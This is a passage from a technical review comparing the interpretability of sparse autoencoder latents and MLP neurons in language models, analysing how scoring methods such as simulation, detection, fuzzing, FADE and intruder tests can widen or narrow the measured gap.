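$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

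JumpReLU autoencoders set weak latent activations to zero and leave strong ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with TopK autoencoders and with Gated autoencoders, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. They trained autoencoders of each type, all with about 131,000 latents, on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, with five or six levels of sparsity for each combination.

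Google's Gemini Flash wrote each description from passages that activated the latent to different degrees, then simulated the latent's activations on those same passages. The score was again the Pearson correlation.

Testing a description on the same passages used to write it makes the task easier. If all the passages about a latent's topic come from sports reports, a description that mentions sport will fit them, even if the latent has nothing to do with sport. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the test in their discussion as predicting "new activations", which does not match their methods section. The reuse affects all three types of autoencoder, so it matters less for comparing them than for judging how well the descriptions would work on other text.

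The three types of autoencoder had similar scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a "small but notable improvement" in the mean score from Gated to JumpReLU autoencoders, but scores varied much more within each type than between types. The means appear only in charts.

They also asked five people to judge whether latents had a single meaning. Each person rated one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, for a total of 405 ratings, or 135 per type. The distributions were again similar. With samples of this size, a difference of ten percentage points between two types could easily go undetected. For an answer that about half the latents receive, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

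$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{135}} \approx 0.12$$

Neither the automated nor the human study included neurons. The automated study included a random baseline, an untrained JumpReLU dictionary for the residual stream at layer 20. Its latents scored much worse than the trained ones, but their mean score was clearly above zero, so a description can partly predict even the activations of a random direction.

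This baseline shows that training improves the scores, but the size of the improvement is harder to judge. Trained latents seemed to score worst at layer 20, so comparing the untrained dictionary with an average over all three layers exaggerates the effect of training. The untrained dictionary is also a poor substitute for a neuron baseline. In EleutherAI's comparison, Gemma's top-32 neurons scored slightly higher than an untrained dictionary. If simulation scores follow the same pattern, neurons would have scored between the untrained and trained latents.

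### The Gemma Scope releases

Google DeepMind later released hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, including those that EleutherAI used for its comparison with neurons. The accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), has a section on interpretability, but it reproduces the earlier study's results instead of adding new ones. Where the first paper noted a small improvement, Lieberum and colleagues describe the same results as showing "little discernible difference" between the three types. The two papers should count as one piece of evidence about the choice of autoencoder, not the choice between latents and neurons.

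Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models. In its technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) switched from simulation to a form of detection. Their explainer also receives passages on which the latent is inactive, whereas EleutherAI's receives only those on which it is active, so even these two detection scores are not directly comparable.

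McDougall and colleagues report scores for latents from four layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, but again none for neurons. Latents that fire more often were slightly less interpretable. Neurons usually fire more often than latents, so frequency might explain part of the gap between them in other studies, but a slight trend among latents is weak evidence about neurons. Dictionaries with more active latents per token scored about as well as sparser ones, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that their pattern explanations got worse with more active latents. The effect of sparsity evidently depends on the kind of explanation or how it is scored.

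### Why a neuron score from one paper cannot be subtracted from a latent score in another

Bills and colleagues scored neurons by simulation, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored latents, also by simulation. The difference between their average scores can't be attributed to the kind of unit alone, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

| | Bills and colleagues | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
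|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 2 9B |
| Units | MLP neurons | latents for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs |
| Explainer and scorer | GPT-4 | Gemini Flash |
| Text for the description | passages with the highest activations | passages with a range of activations |
| Text for the test | other passages | the same passages |
| Prediction for each token | average over the probabilities of 0 to 10 | a predicted value |
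| Formula | Pearson correlation | Pearson correlation |

The choice of test passages alone can create a gap between scores. For example, a unit might fire equally strongly on dollar signs and pound signs. If the explainer receives only passages with dollar signs, it might describe the unit as "dollar signs". If the scorer is then tested on the same passages, as in the Gemma study, it can make perfect predictions and the score is 1.

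Now suppose the test uses ten tokens of new text, as in OpenAI's study, including one dollar sign and one pound sign. The unit has an activation of 8 on both signs and 0 elsewhere, but the scorer predicts 8 for the dollar sign and 0 for everything else. The true activations have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and the predictions have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The average product of the two is 6.4, so the correlation is

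$$r = \frac{6.4 - 1.6 \times 0.8}{3.2 \times 2.4} \approx 0.67$$

Subtracting the second score from the first gives a gap of 0.33, although both scores belong to the same unit with the same description.

Both studies use the Pearson correlation, but their scores can also differ because of how they turn the scorer's output into a prediction. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The scorer is certain of the first three zeros, but gives the last token a 60% probability of being 0 and a 40% probability of being 10. OpenAI's method averages the possible values, weighted by probability, so the predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the correlation is 1. If a study used the most likely value instead, all four predictions would be 0 and the correlation would be undefined. Bricken and colleagues counted undefined correlations as 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not specify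 how they obtained a value from Gemini Flash, so the size of this effect is unknown.

These differences could favour either the latents or the neurons. Reusing the passages probably raises the latents' scores. The size of Gemma 2 9B would lower them, because it has about six times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and OpenAI reported that its technique works poorly on larger models. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini Flash could change the scores in either direction. A difference between the two averages could therefore be larger or smaller than the real gap, or even have the wrong sign.

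Outside researchers could make the missing comparisons, because OpenAI has released its dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Google DeepMind has released those in Gemma Scope. With a suitable explainer, they could score latents and a random sample of MLP neurons from the same layers, using the same passages and prompts for both.

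## How much does the gap depend on the scoring method?

The gap between latents and neurons may vary with the scoring method, even when both are scored using the same passages and prompts. Latents have mostly scored higher under simulation, detection, fuzzing and Anthropic's tests without descriptions. However, when Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) scored latents and neurons in Gemma 2 2B on four measures in *FADE*, neurons did better on one.

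### How closely do the methods agree?

Paulo and colleagues scored the descriptions of 800 latents in Gemma 2 9B with five methods: simulation, detection, fuzzing, surprisal scoring and embedding scoring. The last two were new, and both use a description to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that don't.

Surprisal scoring uses a language model that has had no training in following instructions. The model calculates how probable a passage $x$ is after the description, and how probable it is after a filler description $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences":

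$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

A good description should make active passages more probable without doing the same for inactive ones.

Embedding scoring uses a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, that turns texts into vectors. It scores each passage by the similarity between its vector and the description's. This method is far cheaper than the others, costing about $50 for 100,000 latents, compared with $588 for detection.

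Both methods use the AUROC, the probability that a random active passage has a higher value than a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5. The median latent scored 0.67 on embedding, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions.

The table gives the rank correlations between the methods. The last column comes from a separate test, in which people used a four-point scale to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages.

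| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.73 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree well because both depend on which tokens activate the latent. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend more on what the whole passage is about. For example, one latent fires on connecting words such as "plus". It scored 0.73 on simulation because the scorer found the right word, but only 0.43 on embedding because the sentences around "plus" had nothing else in common. Another latent, which fires in passages that mention movement, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation because the scorer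 picked the wrong words.

Some of the disagreement comes from the scorer's mistakes. On a smaller set of 100 latents, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and its correlation with detection from 0.31 to 0.38.

Humans rated only 81 descriptions, which is too few to tell which of the three best methods is closest to human judgement. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection.

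All these correlations were measured on latents, so they don't show that the methods would rank neurons similarly. Puri and colleagues provide some evidence that they might not. They took another group's neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had been optimised for simulation, and compared the top 10% by simulation score with the whole sample. The top 10% did only slightly better on two of the FADE measures, and worse on purity, which penalises a neuron for responding strongly to anything outside its description.

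Two scoring methods could correlate highly and still give different gaps between the average latent and the average neuron, because correlation reflects the order of the units, not the level of their scores. Detection and fuzzing do give similar gaps in Gemma 2 9B (0.15 and 0.14), but this does not follow from a high correlation between them.

### Scoring a unit's effect

Paulo and colleagues also introduced intervention scoring, which concerns what a latent does to the model's output. They activate the latent artificially while the model continues a prompt, and ask whether the resulting text makes the description more probable:

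$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. The researchers therefore adjust the strength for each latent until the model's next-token predictions change by a set amount.

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents had higher intervention scores than those of an untrained dictionary. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some latents that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. The same could be true of neurons, but the experiment did not test them.

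### How a test can widen or narrow the gap

Latents usually fire less often than neurons, and scoring formulas react to this in opposite ways. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of passages and a neuron on 20%, and their descriptions are equally good. In both cases the scorer recognises a share $R = 0.9$ of the active passages and wrongly accepts a share $F = 0.02$ of the inactive ones. If the unit is active on a share $p$ of all passages, the scorer accepts a share $m = pR + (1-p)F$, and the correlation between its answers and the truth is

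$$r = \frac{p\,(R - m)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,m(1-m)}}$$

| Score | Latent | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary text | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy on ordinary text if the scorer always answers "inactive" | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Correlation on ordinary text | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of active and inactive passages | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The latent scores higher than the neuron on plain accuracy, and its lead would be even larger if the scorer ignored the description. The neuron scores much higher on correlation, because false alarms far outnumber the latent's few real activations, as in Bricken and colleagues' weighted scores. The two units score the same when there are equal numbers of active and inactive passages, as they should if the aim is to compare the descriptions.

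In ordinary text, only 4% of the passages that the scorer accepts would activate the latent, compared with 92% for the neuron, but a balanced score does not reflect this difference.

The choice of inactive passages also matters. Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage rarely contains the word a latent responds to, and an overly broad description can still score well. Neurons fire on more kinds of text, so their inactive passages may be harder to tell from the active ones. If so, random inactive passages widen the gap.

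Testing on the strongest activations probably narrows the gap between latents and neurons, because it can hide a neuron's other meanings. The sort evaluation can therefore give different results for top examples than for examples from the whole activation range.

A weak scorer narrows the gap too. Suppose a scorer applies the description correctly on a share $q$ of passages and guesses on the rest. If a perfect reader of the description would score $s$, this scorer's result is

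$$s' = 0.5 + q\,(s - 0.5)$$

so every gap shrinks by the factor $q$. EleutherAI argued that detection suits small scorers better than simulation does, because it is an easier task and closer to what they learned in training. Even so, scores for the same descriptions fell when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model, from a median of 0.74 to 0.70 on detection and from 0.76 to 0.70 on fuzzing.

On fuzzing, the median latent's lead over chance fell from 0.26 to 0.20, a drop of about 23%. If neurons lost the same proportion, Gemma's gap of 0.14 would shrink to about 0.11, even though the units and descriptions were the same. This is only an estimate, because the test of smaller scorers covered only latents.

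Scoring methods also differ in how much a better description raises the score. Human-written descriptions did no better than Llama 3.1 70B's on fuzzing, but their median simulation score was 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Llama's. If a better explainer would help neurons more than latents, the difference might show up in simulation scores but not in fuzzing scores.

### A measure on which neurons lead

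FADE stands for Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation. In the main comparison, Puri and colleagues took 1,000 random neurons from the MLP at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 1,000 random latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream at the same layer. An explainer described each unit from 15 sentences, drawn from the 1,000 that activated it most strongly among 89 million. GPT-4o mini then helped to measure four properties:

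- **Clarity.** GPT-4o mini writes new text that fits the description. The test compares the unit's activations on this text with those on ordinary sentences.
- **Responsiveness.** GPT-4o mini reads 500 ordinary sentences and rates whether the described concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. After dropping the middle group, the test compares the unit's activations on the other two.
- **Purity.** Using the same ratings, the test checks whether the unit's strongest activations all occur on sentences with the concept.
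- **Faithfulness.** The researchers change the unit's activation while the model writes and measure how much more often the concept appears.

Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula

$$G = \lvert 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1 \rvert$$

which is 1 if the activations separate the two groups of text perfectly and close to 0 if they do not separate them at all. Purity is the average precision, meaning the precision averaged over all possible activation thresholds, with more weight on thresholds that capture more of the concept.

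| Measure | Neurons | Latents, dictionary of 16,000 | Latents, dictionary of 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The neurons' lead in clarity, which is 0.10 over the smaller dictionary, is too large to be due to chance. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 1,000 units in each group, the standard error of a difference in mean scores is at most 0.022. The 0.04 difference in responsiveness is less certain.

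In the larger dictionary, latents also score lower than neurons on responsiveness. This conflicts with the results for Gemma 2 9B, where the larger dictionary had higher fuzzing and detection scores. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to find the exact words.

The same problem could explain the low clarity scores. One unit in the study responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Suppose GPT-4o mini writes 20 sentences about belts, and only four contain the idiom. If a latent fires only on those four, the other 16 tie with the ordinary sentences at zero activation. If ties count as half, the AUROC is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, and clarity is 0.2.

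A neuron that is slightly active on most text could score much higher. If its activation on a typical belt sentence is higher than on 80% of ordinary sentences, the AUROC is 0.8 and clarity is 0.6. Clarity therefore rewards the neuron's weak preference but not the latent's response to something very close to its description.

Clarity is also a poor test for polysemanticity. A neuron with five meanings can score well if the explainer describes one of them accurately, because the generated text contains only that theme and the others may be rare in the ordinary sentences. Purity does count the other meanings against the neuron, and latents score better than neurons on it in both dictionaries. FADE therefore gives good evidence that latents can be harder to describe precisely, but weak evidence that neurons have clearer meanings.

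### How much depends on the layer and the description

The layer favours neurons. The researchers scored neurons at four depths, and layer 20 had the highest clarity, responsiveness and purity.

| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Between layers 12 and 20, the neurons' clarity rises by 0.23, more than twice their lead over latents from the smaller dictionary. Puri and colleagues caution that they tuned their method for writing descriptions on layer 20, which may explain part of the advantage. They do not report latents at the other layers, so the neurons' lead in clarity may be specific to layer 20.

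The descriptions matter about as much as the choice of unit. For latents from the smaller dictionary, Neuronpedia's existing descriptions scored only 0.43 on clarity, 0.67 on responsiveness and 0.60 on purity. With those descriptions, the same latents would have scored below the neurons on all three measures. Giving the explainer 50 example sentences instead of five raised clarity by 0.06 for neurons and 0.04 for latents, so more examples did not remove the neurons' lead.

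Faithfulness is the least reliable of the four comparisons because the researchers steered the two kinds of unit differently. They multiplied a neuron's current activation by factors from −50 to 50, but set a latent to multiples of its highest activation in the dataset. If a neuron's activation on a passage is close to zero, multiplying it by 50 changes it little, while the change to a latent is always large. The neurons' score of 0.01 may therefore be low mainly because the intervention was too weak.

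### Tests with generated text and steering

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) also tested both neurons and latents. The neurons came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the latents from Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the study does not compare the two directly. But its tests show how a scoring rule can favour one kind of unit.

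In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five. When the explainer worked from activating examples, 85.6% of neuron descriptions passed, compared with about 57% for the residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B.

Besides the difference in models, the pass rule favours neurons. Given an unrelated description, a neuron that is always somewhat active would pass about half the time, because one of the two averages must be higher. A latent that doesn't fire on any of the ten sentences fails, because both averages are zero. If a latent fires on 1% of sentences, the probability that it fires on at least one of the ten is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$, so it would pass only about 5% of the time. A fair comparison would subtract a separate chance level for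 each unit.

The output test is better suited to comparing latents with neurons. The researchers steer the model with the described unit and with each of two random units, and a judge picks which of the three resulting sets of texts fits the description. A judge who guessed would be right 33% of the time. As in intervention scoring, the researchers match steering strength across units by its effect on the model's predictions, which avoids the weakness of FADE's faithfulness test.

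For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right for 49% of descriptions based on activating examples and 57% of descriptions based on the tokens that the latent makes more likely. A description can therefore do well on one test and worse on the other. The researchers compared both kinds of description by hand for 100 latents and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% were unrelated. In the rest, the two descriptions were complementary or one was a more general version of the other.

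No one has yet applied this matched steering test to latents and neurons of the same model. The best evidence on output effects is still Bricken and colleagues' output-token test, in which latents scored 74% and neurons 58%.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose use an intruder test, which scores a unit without a description. A judge sees five passages, four of which activate the unit to a similar degree, and has to pick the one that does not activate it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

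They tried this on 56 latents from dictionaries for four MLP layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, higher than for any of the description-based methods above, partly because the people and the model did exactly the same task.

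As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, 7 points above chance, so the gap could hardly exceed 7 points even if neurons were completely uninterpretable.

Paulo and Belrose tested only latents, so their study does not measure a gap. But one can work out how the test would treat a neuron with two equally common and easily recognised meanings. The four active passages are all on one theme with a probability of 1/8, split two and two with a probability of 3/8, and split three and one with a probability of 1/2. In the first two cases, the intruder is the only passage without a partner, so the judge can find it. In the last case, two passages look out of place and the judge has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is

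$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

On the intruder test, a score of 0.75 is 69% of the distance between chance and a perfect score. On detection, a description that covers one of a neuron's two meanings also allows at most 0.75, but that is only 50% of the distance. The intruder test therefore penalizes neurons with two meanings less. If a neuron has so many meanings that the four active passages usually have nothing in common, the judge can only guess.

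### Failures that a single score hides

*DECODE*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), is a tool for finding out why an automated description failed. It separates failures caused by the dictionary from those caused by the explainer, which might miss a shared word ending or the passages' topic. The researchers tried it with three experts on a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

One of their failure types could make latents look better than they are. Two latents may divide a concept arbitrarily. For example, each might fire on a random selection of mathematical terms. Each latent then looks as if it has a single clear meaning. The description "mathematical terms" would separate its active passages from random text, but could not predict which of the two latents fires on a given term. Scoring each latent separately misses this. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar latents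 as the inactive examples, which would reveal the problem and probably lower the latents' scores.

Failures by the explainer can instead lower the latents' scores. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note that some latents respond to such specific patterns that the explainer misses the trigger or describes it too vaguely. They sample from a latent's whole activation range, but think it sensible to describe neurons from the examples that activate them most strongly, because neurons' activations are often noisy. A comparison that followed this practice would give the explainer different evidence for latents and neurons, which could account for part of the gap.

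### The methods side by side

The tests differ in chance level, sampling and likely bias. The last column is inferred from each test's design, because few of these effects have been measured on both latents and neurons.

| Method | What it tests | Chance level | Activations sampled | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, top and random text | activation on each token | 0 | strongest, plus random text | narrows it if top examples hide a neuron's other meanings |
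| Simulation, random text only | activation on each token | 0 | as in ordinary text | narrows it, because false alarms outweigh rare activations |
| Detection | which passages are active | 0.5 | whole range | widens it if inactive passages are too easy |
| Fuzzing | which passages have the right tokens marked | 0.5 | whole range | widens it if wrongly marked tokens are too easy |
| Surprisal | whether the description makes active passages more probable | 0.5 | whole range | unclear |
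| Embedding | whether active passages resemble the description | 0.5 | whole range | narrows it if latents depend on single tokens |
| Intervention | whether steered text makes the description more probable | about 0 | activation set by the researchers | unclear |
| Sort evaluation | which of two units an example activates | 0.5 | strongest or whole range | narrows it if only top examples count |
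| FADE clarity | whether text written from the description activates the unit | just above 0 | generated text | narrows or reverses it |
| FADE responsiveness | whether activations are higher when the concept is present | just above 0 | strongest, plus lower ranges | unclear |
| FADE purity | whether strong activations occur only with the concept | share of sentences with the concept | strongest, plus lower ranges | widens it, because other meanings count against neurons |
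| FADE faithfulness | whether steering produces the concept | about 0 | activation set by the researchers | widens it, because neurons get a weaker push |
| Input test | whether five matching sentences activate the unit more than five others | about 0.5 for always-active units, near 0 for rare ones | generated text | narrows or reverses it |
| Output test | which of three sets of text comes from steering the unit | 0.33 | activation set by the researchers | unclear |
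| Intruder test | which of five passages is inactive | 0.2 | one tenth of the range at a time | narrows it for neurons with two meanings |

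## When do neurons score as well as dictionary latents?

Neurons score nearly as well as latents when a study uses an MLP's hidden activations and counts only the strongest ones. Two recent studies of open-weight models report this. Better descriptions can also raise a neuron's score, as can training the model to use few neurons at a time.

### Which numbers count as neurons?

Researchers have used an MLP's hidden activations $h$, its outputs and the residual-stream channels as baselines for dictionaries, sometimes calling all three neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 hidden activations and 4,096 output coordinates. Every output coordinate is a weighted sum of all the hidden activations:

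$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{14{,}336} W_{ji}\, h_i$$

Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, an output coordinate would blend thousands of them.

Of the three, only the hidden activations have a privileged basis, because only they come straight out of the nonlinearity. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The two results differ, so replacing the hidden axes with others would change what the network computes.

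Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters for finding circuits, meaning small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents", after which it should prefer "are" to "is". For each kind of unit, they estimated how much every unit contributed to that preference, kept the largest contributors, and set all other units to their average activation. They then calculated

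$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If these three give values of 5, 4 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is $3/4$.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, though at first still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. When the researchers switched to a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and the difference from latents trained on MLP outputs disappeared.

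This experiment measures circuit size, not explanation scores. Two hundred neurons could control the choice of verb even if nobody could describe any of them. But the experiment does show how a weak baseline can make latents look better than they are, since earlier circuit studies had compared latents with MLP outputs. The same problem could affect EleutherAI's comparison, because it is unclear which kind of neuron EleutherAI used.

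### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

The output of an MLP has the same form as the output of a sparse dictionary:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i h_i\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$, the output weights of neuron $i$, corresponds to a latent's direction, and $h_i$ to the latent's activation. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) therefore treated neurons as a dictionary that needs no training and tested them on SAEBench, a set of standard evaluations for sparse autoencoders.

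One of these tests is a form of detection. Ye and colleagues scored neurons with no limit on how many could be active, and again with only the ten most active kept on each token. They compared both versions with sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs and, for Gemma, also with a transcoder.

| Units | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
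| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| Neurons, no limit | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Top-10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised network | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Without a limit on the number of neurons kept, neurons score about 0.07 below the autoencoder's latents. When only the top 10 are kept, the gap shrinks to 0.01 in both models. In Gemma, the top-10 neurons score 0.018 below the transcoder's latents.

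The random network is a baseline for the other scores. In Gemma, the autoencoder's latents score 0.103 above it, the top-10 neurons 0.093, and the neurons without a limit 0.031. The top-10 neurons therefore have about 90% of the latents' lead over the random network, and in Llama they have 94%.

The table in the paper gives an uncertainty of about ±0.27 for the latents' scores and labels it as two standard errors, but the figure probably describes how much individual units vary. Half of 0.27 is close to 0.14, the standard deviation between individual latents implied by EleutherAI's Gemma data. If so, the averages are more precise than the label suggests. If the label is right, the differences between the averages could all be noise.

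The top-10 neurons score highly but account for only 16% of the variance of the MLP's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, while the autoencoders account for 70% and 59%. When Ye and colleagues kept more neurons, explanation scores fell. Ameisen and colleagues found the same trade-off with thresholds.

Ye and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by activation multiplied by the length of the output weights, which Ameisen and colleagues did not include in their threshold. In Ye's two models, this ranking changed the explanation scores by at most 0.001 and left the explained variance the same to three decimals, which suggests that both rankings kept nearly the same neurons.

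### A human rating with a different result

One of the paper's authors also sorted 50 units of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B into three categories, using the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly. The rater did not know where each unit came from.

| Units | Surface pattern, such as one word | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, no limit | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-k neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
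| Sparse autoencoder latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

By this count, 15 of the 50 autoencoder latents had a recognisable pattern, about as many as the neurons (14 without a top-k limit and 18 with one). The transcoder did better, with 27, but most of the additional patterns were surface patterns. Its advantage over neurons without the limit is larger than expected by chance. Its advantage over the top-k neurons is 18 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so it could be due to chance.

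These results differ greatly from Bricken and colleagues' blinded check, in which the median rating was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. Their model had only one layer, and they rated activation intervals on a finer scale. Both checks relied on a single rater with a stake in the result, though Ye's rater had an interest in neurons doing well.

Ye's rater also guessed which of four kinds each unit was, so chance accuracy was 25%. The rater correctly identified neurons without a top-k limit 86% of the time, because they tend to have small activations with a high variance. Accuracy for the other three kinds was between 13% and 28%. Hiding the labels is therefore not enough to blind a rater when neurons have no top-k limit, but it works much better with top-k neurons, whose activations look like those of latents.

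### Splitting neurons by sign

The neurons in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models have a complication that the simple ReLU formula leaves out. Their MLPs are gated, which means that each activation is the product of two readings of the input $x$:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up},i} \cdot x$$

Because $u_i$ can be negative, a neuron can have strong activations of either sign. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose most positive activations are on text that mentions the eastern Sierra or beers from the east coast, and whose most negative are on text about Portland and Puget Sound. A study would miss half of this neuron's behaviour if it kept only positive activations, and would mix two opposite themes if it ignored the sign.

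Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. The algebra supports this. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and the activation is roughly

$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac14\big[(u_i + g_i)^2 - (u_i - g_i)^2\big]$$

The activation is strongly positive when the first square is much larger than the second, and strongly negative when the second is much larger than the first. Strong positive activations therefore depend on the direction $w_{\text{up},i} + w_{\text{gate},i}$ and strong negative ones on $w_{\text{up},i} - w_{\text{gate},i}$, so the positive and negative halves of the neuron each have their own input direction, much as a latent does.

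Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these units with the latents of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, using the sort evaluation at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They ran 500 trials for each configuration, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and chose the ten excerpts for each unit in two ways:

- **Top sampling** takes the ten excerpts with the highest activations.
- **Quantile sampling** sorts all of a unit's excerpts by activation, divides them into ten groups of equal size, and takes one excerpt from each.

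Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents with top sampling, but their accuracy fell noticeably relative to the latents' with quantile sampling. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart, and with 500 trials, a small gap is possible even under top sampling. If both kinds of unit had a true accuracy of about 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points.

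Top sampling also covers very little of what a neuron does. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after the split. If 64 are active on each token, the average unit is active on

$$\frac{64}{20{,}480} \approx 0.31\% \text{ of tokens,}$$

or about 31,000 times in the 10 million tokens that the study searched. Ten excerpts represent about one in 3,000 of those activations. The average latent in the sparser Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for this model fires about 1,800 times in the same amount of text, so its ten strongest examples represent a much larger share of its activity. That neurons match latents on their top examples is a real finding, but it applies to an extreme part of the range.

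Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked beyond the very highest activations. For each of 50 random neurons, they took the 4,096 strongest activations in a million tokens, about 0.4% of the text, which is close to what a limit of 64 would keep. They divided these into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Given an excerpt and two clusters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cluster 93% of the time. Evidently, one neuron covers several themes that a reader can tell apart, even at activation levels that a typical limit keeps. The experiment doesn't show how far latents differ from neurons in this, because a clustering algorithm could probably find clusters within a latent too.

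Neuron 5039 in the layer fires on "red", but also on words about transparency and visibility. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with two latents that fire only on "red" at their highest activations. The output direction of one latent is close to a mixture of four neurons, with the largest weights on neuron 5039 (0.68) and a neuron for colour words (0.38). The latent's cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.85 with this mixture and 0.73 with neuron 5039 alone. This latent combines several ambiguous neurons into a unit with a clearer meaning, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

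### Latents that copy single neurons

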